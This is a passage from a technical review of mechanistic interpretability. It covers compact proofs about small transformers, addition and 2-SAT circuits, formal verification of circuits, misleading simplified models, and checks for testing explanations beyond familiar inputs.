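*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that aims to test such predictions on stronger models and much harder problems. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved and predict whether the model will still solve it after changes such as new variable names or irrelevant extra information. They may use the model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. The models come from the top entries in an earlier mathematics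 competition. The organisers scheduled the final results for December 2026.

The organisers also showed that such changes can affect leading commercial models. Rephrasing one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typos to another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The organisers chose these cases to illustrate large drops, so the figures don't show how common such failures are. The figures also measure only outputs, not whether anyone could have predicted the drops from the mechanism.

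The organisers tried two simple predictors on an open model with 8 billion parameters, using a balanced sample where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, which is barely better than guessing given the spread of 7.5 points between test runs. A classifier that used the model's confidence while it wrote out its solution was right 69% of the time.

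## Proving a mechanism correct, and how interpretations mislead

A method that predicts failures from the mechanism can still be wrong about an untested input. A proof can cover every input in a defined range, and understanding the mechanism can make the proof much shorter. But an explanation that looks convincing on familiar inputs often fails a stricter check.

### Short proofs about a small network

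In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head and about 8,300 parameters. On average, they were correct on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but each extra number in the input requires at least 64 times as much computation.

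The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the input 31, 12, 50, 7 nearly all the attention goes to the 50.

A shorter proof checks only simpler inputs, using the fact that attention only averages. The example contains 31 and 12 besides the largest number, 50, and the last, 7. If the network is right on all the inputs that keep the 50 and the final 7 but use only one of the other two numbers, such as 31, 31, 50, 7 and 12, 12, 50, 7, it must also be right on the example, which mixes them.

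Even shorter proofs also use how quickly attention grows with the size of a number. A number 5 below the largest gets less than 1/480 of the largest number's attention, so it hardly matters which small number it is. The proofs therefore assume the most harmful one without checking the others.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
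| Check only the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also skip small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

An input counts as correct only if the proof establishes that the network answers it correctly, so the proved accuracy is a lower bound on the true accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the proof has to allow for the worst case. The proved accuracy can therefore be used to grade the explanation. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be higher for networks whose attention fitted the simple description more closely.

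### Why small errors add up in a proof

Suppose one part of a network lowers the margin by 3 on even inputs and raises it by 3 on odd ones, while another part does the reverse. Together they never change the margin. But a proof that bounds each part separately by its worst case has to allow for a drop of 6, even though the two worst cases never occur on the same input.

Knowing the pattern solves this problem. In the shortest proofs about the maximum, Gross and colleagues moved the average effect of one part to the other before looking for the worst case. Without this step, a proof of about the same length established an accuracy of only 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

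Often the errors have no known pattern. Many unrelated errors mostly cancel in practice, as pixel changes chosen by coin toss do, but anyone writing a proof has to assume that they all go in the harmful direction. The proof can therefore fail even for a network that is almost always right.

Gross and colleagues call such leftovers "structureless" noise. The attention scores in their networks come from multiplying several matrices, and the product is very simple, with one pattern about 620 times as strong as the next. When they simplified each matrix separately, the errors were small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound was worthless. To show that the errors cancel, they would have had to multiply out the full matrices, which a short proof is supposed to avoid.

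They suspect that in many cases the cancellation has no short, understandable reason. One alternative is to give up the guarantee and estimate what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, has since pursued this approach.

The same obstacle appeared in a network that adds numbers using angles. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained its middle layer as estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. The estimate was off by 3% to 5%, but the best error bound they could prove without trying every input was 48% to 70%. The errors from overlaps and gaps between the rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to account for this in the bound.

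A weak bound can also mean that the explanation is wrong. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports short proofs for a large fraction of the networks it examined. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the proposed explanation. The paper also found that two earlier explanations had missed much of the networks' internal structure.

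### An addition circuit and its rare failures

An earlier paper by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez explained how a one-layer transformer adds numbers. For each column, the network computes the last digit of the column's sum and whether that column alone produces a carry. The network was right 99% of the time, but it answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The units add up to 11, so 1 is carried to the tens. The tens digits add up to only 9, so the network misses the carry produced when the 1 from the units brings their sum to 10.

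The explanation thus predicted which sums would fail. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) made two changes to remedy this. They added a second layer, and they changed 60% of the training examples to include more of the difficult cases, for addition mostly by making more columns add up to 9. Adding difficult examples alone sped up training but did not reduce the loss. Adding attention heads to a single layer did not reduce it either.

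From the improved networks, Quirke and colleagues derived an exact method that works from left to right:

1. Label each column 0 if its digits add up to 8 or less, 1 if they add up to 10 or more, and U (uncertain) if they add up to 9.
2. Replace each U with the label of the next column to the right, and continue until no U is left. The units column can't receive a carry, so a 9 there counts as 0.
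3. Add the resulting carries to the column sums.

In 555 + 448, the labels are U, U and 1, so the first digit of the answer is 1. This method has no borderline cases, unlike a rounded estimate of the carry.

"Verified" here can mean that the method is provably correct as arithmetic, or that experiments support the claim that the networks use it. In the experiments, a program searched each network for parts that could carry out the steps, checked that they occurred in a possible order, and disabled them to see whether the predicted errors appeared. All 27 accurate networks that could add had the required parts. In four of them, the researchers also swapped internal values between problems and confirmed that the carry travels across several columns.

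None of this proves that a network adds correctly. Quirke and colleagues tested each network on a million problems and called it accurate if it got fewer than ten wrong. There are 10 billion problems with two five-digit numbers, so a network that got nine wrong in the test could get about 90,000 wrong overall.

### Checking an explanation step by step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out what an explanation has to satisfy. They divide it into the same steps as the network and state four conditions, which they call axioms:

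- Run from the start, the explanation agrees with the network's internal state after every step.
- Each step also agrees when it starts from the network's own state.
- The final answer stays the same when the explanation replaces all the network's steps up to any point.
- The final answer stays the same when the explanation replaces any single step.

The conditions on single steps aren't enough, because small errors can add up over many steps. An explanation with ten steps, each wrong 2% of the time, could be wrong up to 20% of the time.

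They applied this to a transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)" is satisfiable. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. The transformer correctly classified 99.76% of formulas with ten such brackets and up to five variables.

According to the explanation, the first layer reads the brackets and the second tries out the 32 possible choices. Each of 34 neurons responds to some of these choices, and a single active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable". The explanation's first step matched the network on every test formula, which puts its error rate below 0.004% with 95% confidence.

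Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if any choice from a certain set satisfies the formula. The detailed one also allows some choices to suppress a neuron.

| | Simple | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas where the predicted neuron states were wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Formulas where the answer changed when the explanation replaced these steps | 0.3% | 1.3% |

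The simple description reproduced the network's answers better, even though it was worse at predicting what happens inside the network. A wrong prediction for one neuron often doesn't matter when another active neuron already determines the answer. So explanations can also be correct by coincidence, and someone who compared only the answers would have preferred the less accurate description.

To compare internal states, a tester must decide which states count as the same. Palumbo and colleagues also tested Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition. When they rounded the values in its second step to one decimal place, the explanation disagreed with the network on every input. When they instead counted two states as the same if they had the same effect on later steps, it agreed on every input. This looser definition ignores harmless differences, but also small errors that a tester might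 want to find.

### Proofs for larger networks

Some recent work uses automatic verifiers, programs that prove bounds on a network's outputs over a continuous range of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used one to find circuits in image classifiers. They joined the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then used the verifier to prove that the logits of the circuit and the full network stay close for every small change to a set of pictures.

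The usual method, which compares the two only on sample pictures, found circuits of similar size in under a second. But most of them failed the stricter test:

| Pictures | Sampled circuits that passed | Average time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
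| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The proof guarantees only that the circuit behaves like the network, whose outputs may still be wrong. If the network misclassifies a traffic sign, a perfectly faithful circuit will misclassify it too.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) worked with a language model the size of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. One task was to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that had opened it. A related task used square and curly brackets.

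Somani first removed a rescaling step that is hard to verify, with almost no loss in performance, and then looked for circuits in the modified model by removing connections. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second search used all 512 prompts and produced a circuit that was right on 255 of another 256. The third bracket circuit passed a new test of 512 prompts, but it contained all 144 heads, so it hardly simplified anything.

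To make a proof possible, Somani then replaced attention heads with short programs. The final circuit has three connections and one such program, and it provably picks the right quotation mark on 1,280 listed prompts. For each prompt, the proof also gives the largest change to the last internal state that the answer is certain to survive:

radius = margin / Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights that connect the i-th internal value to the logits of the two quotation marks, and the radius is the amount by which every internal value may change at once. If the margin is 3 and the differences between the weights add up to 200, the radius is 0.015, about the smallest that Somani found. The radius is the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, and it is exact because the last step is a weighted sum.

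Running the model is enough to check its answers to 1,280 prompts. The proof adds the radius, which covers infinitely many internal states. But the proof applies to the altered model and only to the choice between two tokens, so its size is little evidence of how close researchers are to proving things about a whole language model.

### Simplified models that mislead

Most explanations come without proof. Researchers simplify a network until they can understand it and check that the simplified version still behaves like the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this agreement holds on new kinds of input.

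Researchers trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the internal values from which the second layer computes its attention scores, keeping only the directions in which these values vary most. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often differed from it, so a researcher who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new arrangements.

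Another simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It also matched the original model on new arrangements of brackets, but when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. A researcher relying on the simplification would have overestimated the model's accuracy on deeper nesting. Matching the model on one kind of unfamiliar input didn't guarantee matching it on another.

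Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages, especially for predictions that require precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head left 75% of those predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in other languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in real code help to predict the next character.

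They suggest that the simplification keeps strong signals, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and discards weaker ones that matter only on difficult inputs. Fitting the simplification on unfamiliar data as well might therefore reduce the gap. This defence is reasonable, but an important signal can still be too weak for the simplification to keep. Fitting on unfamiliar data also requires knowing which data to include. Even an accurate description of a single attention head can fail on new inputs, because some heads change their role.

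Huang and colleagues offer better evidence for the defenders' side. Their mechanism-based predictions held up much better on changed inputs than ordinary probes did. They tested whether the model still used the mechanism on each new input rather than assuming it did.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two explanations can also fit a network equally well. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with six parts and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1, and 0 otherwise.

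| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 when | x₂ = 1 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ ≠ x₂ | x₁ ≠ x₂ | never |

The network's output always equals x₂. Part 1 alone gives the same result, as do parts 2 and 4 together, and parts 3 and 5 together. These three circuits share no parts, and each gives the correct output on every possible input. Choosing the smallest circuit would leave only part 1, but that wouldn't explain what the other parts do.

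Real networks have such alternatives too. Before Somani replaced the two attention heads chosen for the quotation task with programs, he disabled them, and the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right by another route. Quirke and colleagues found that some heads matter only as a group. Disabling any one of them changed almost nothing, so the usual search missed them.

They reply that different parts can carry out the same algorithm. In their 27 networks, the heads doing each job varied, but the steps were the same. This supports their description of the algorithm, but not the claim that only one particular set of heads is responsible. It also doesn't resolve the example with six parts, where one circuit copies x₂ and another computes it from two other values.

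A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on what replaces the rest of the network. In one of the addition networks, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 parts. When they replaced the others with average values, the circuit retained 94% of the original accuracy. When they used values from other sums, which can carry misleading digits, it retained only 62%. A random set of 48 parts retained none of the accuracy with either replacement. The circuit therefore matters, but "94% faithful" means little unless the researchers also say which replacement they used.

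### Checks that go beyond familiar inputs

An explanation tested only on familiar inputs has the weakness it was supposed to cure, since it can be right there for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Several checks reduce this risk:

- Write down what the explanation predicts for new kinds of input before running the model. Include cases where the proposed mechanism should fail, such as a carry that passes through several nines.
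- Use each set of new inputs only once. Somani moved every test set into the development data after looking at the results, which is why the later failures were informative.
- Compare internal states as well as answers, and decide in advance which differences count.
- Replace the rest of the network in more than one way, including with values that point to a wrong answer.
- Disable the proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, look for a second route.

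The first two checks still depend on someone thinking of the right inputs. A proof covers every input in its range, but someone has to choose that range, and the proof guarantees nothing outside it. Somani's solver found a wrong answer on a short artificial input outside the 1,280 prompts.
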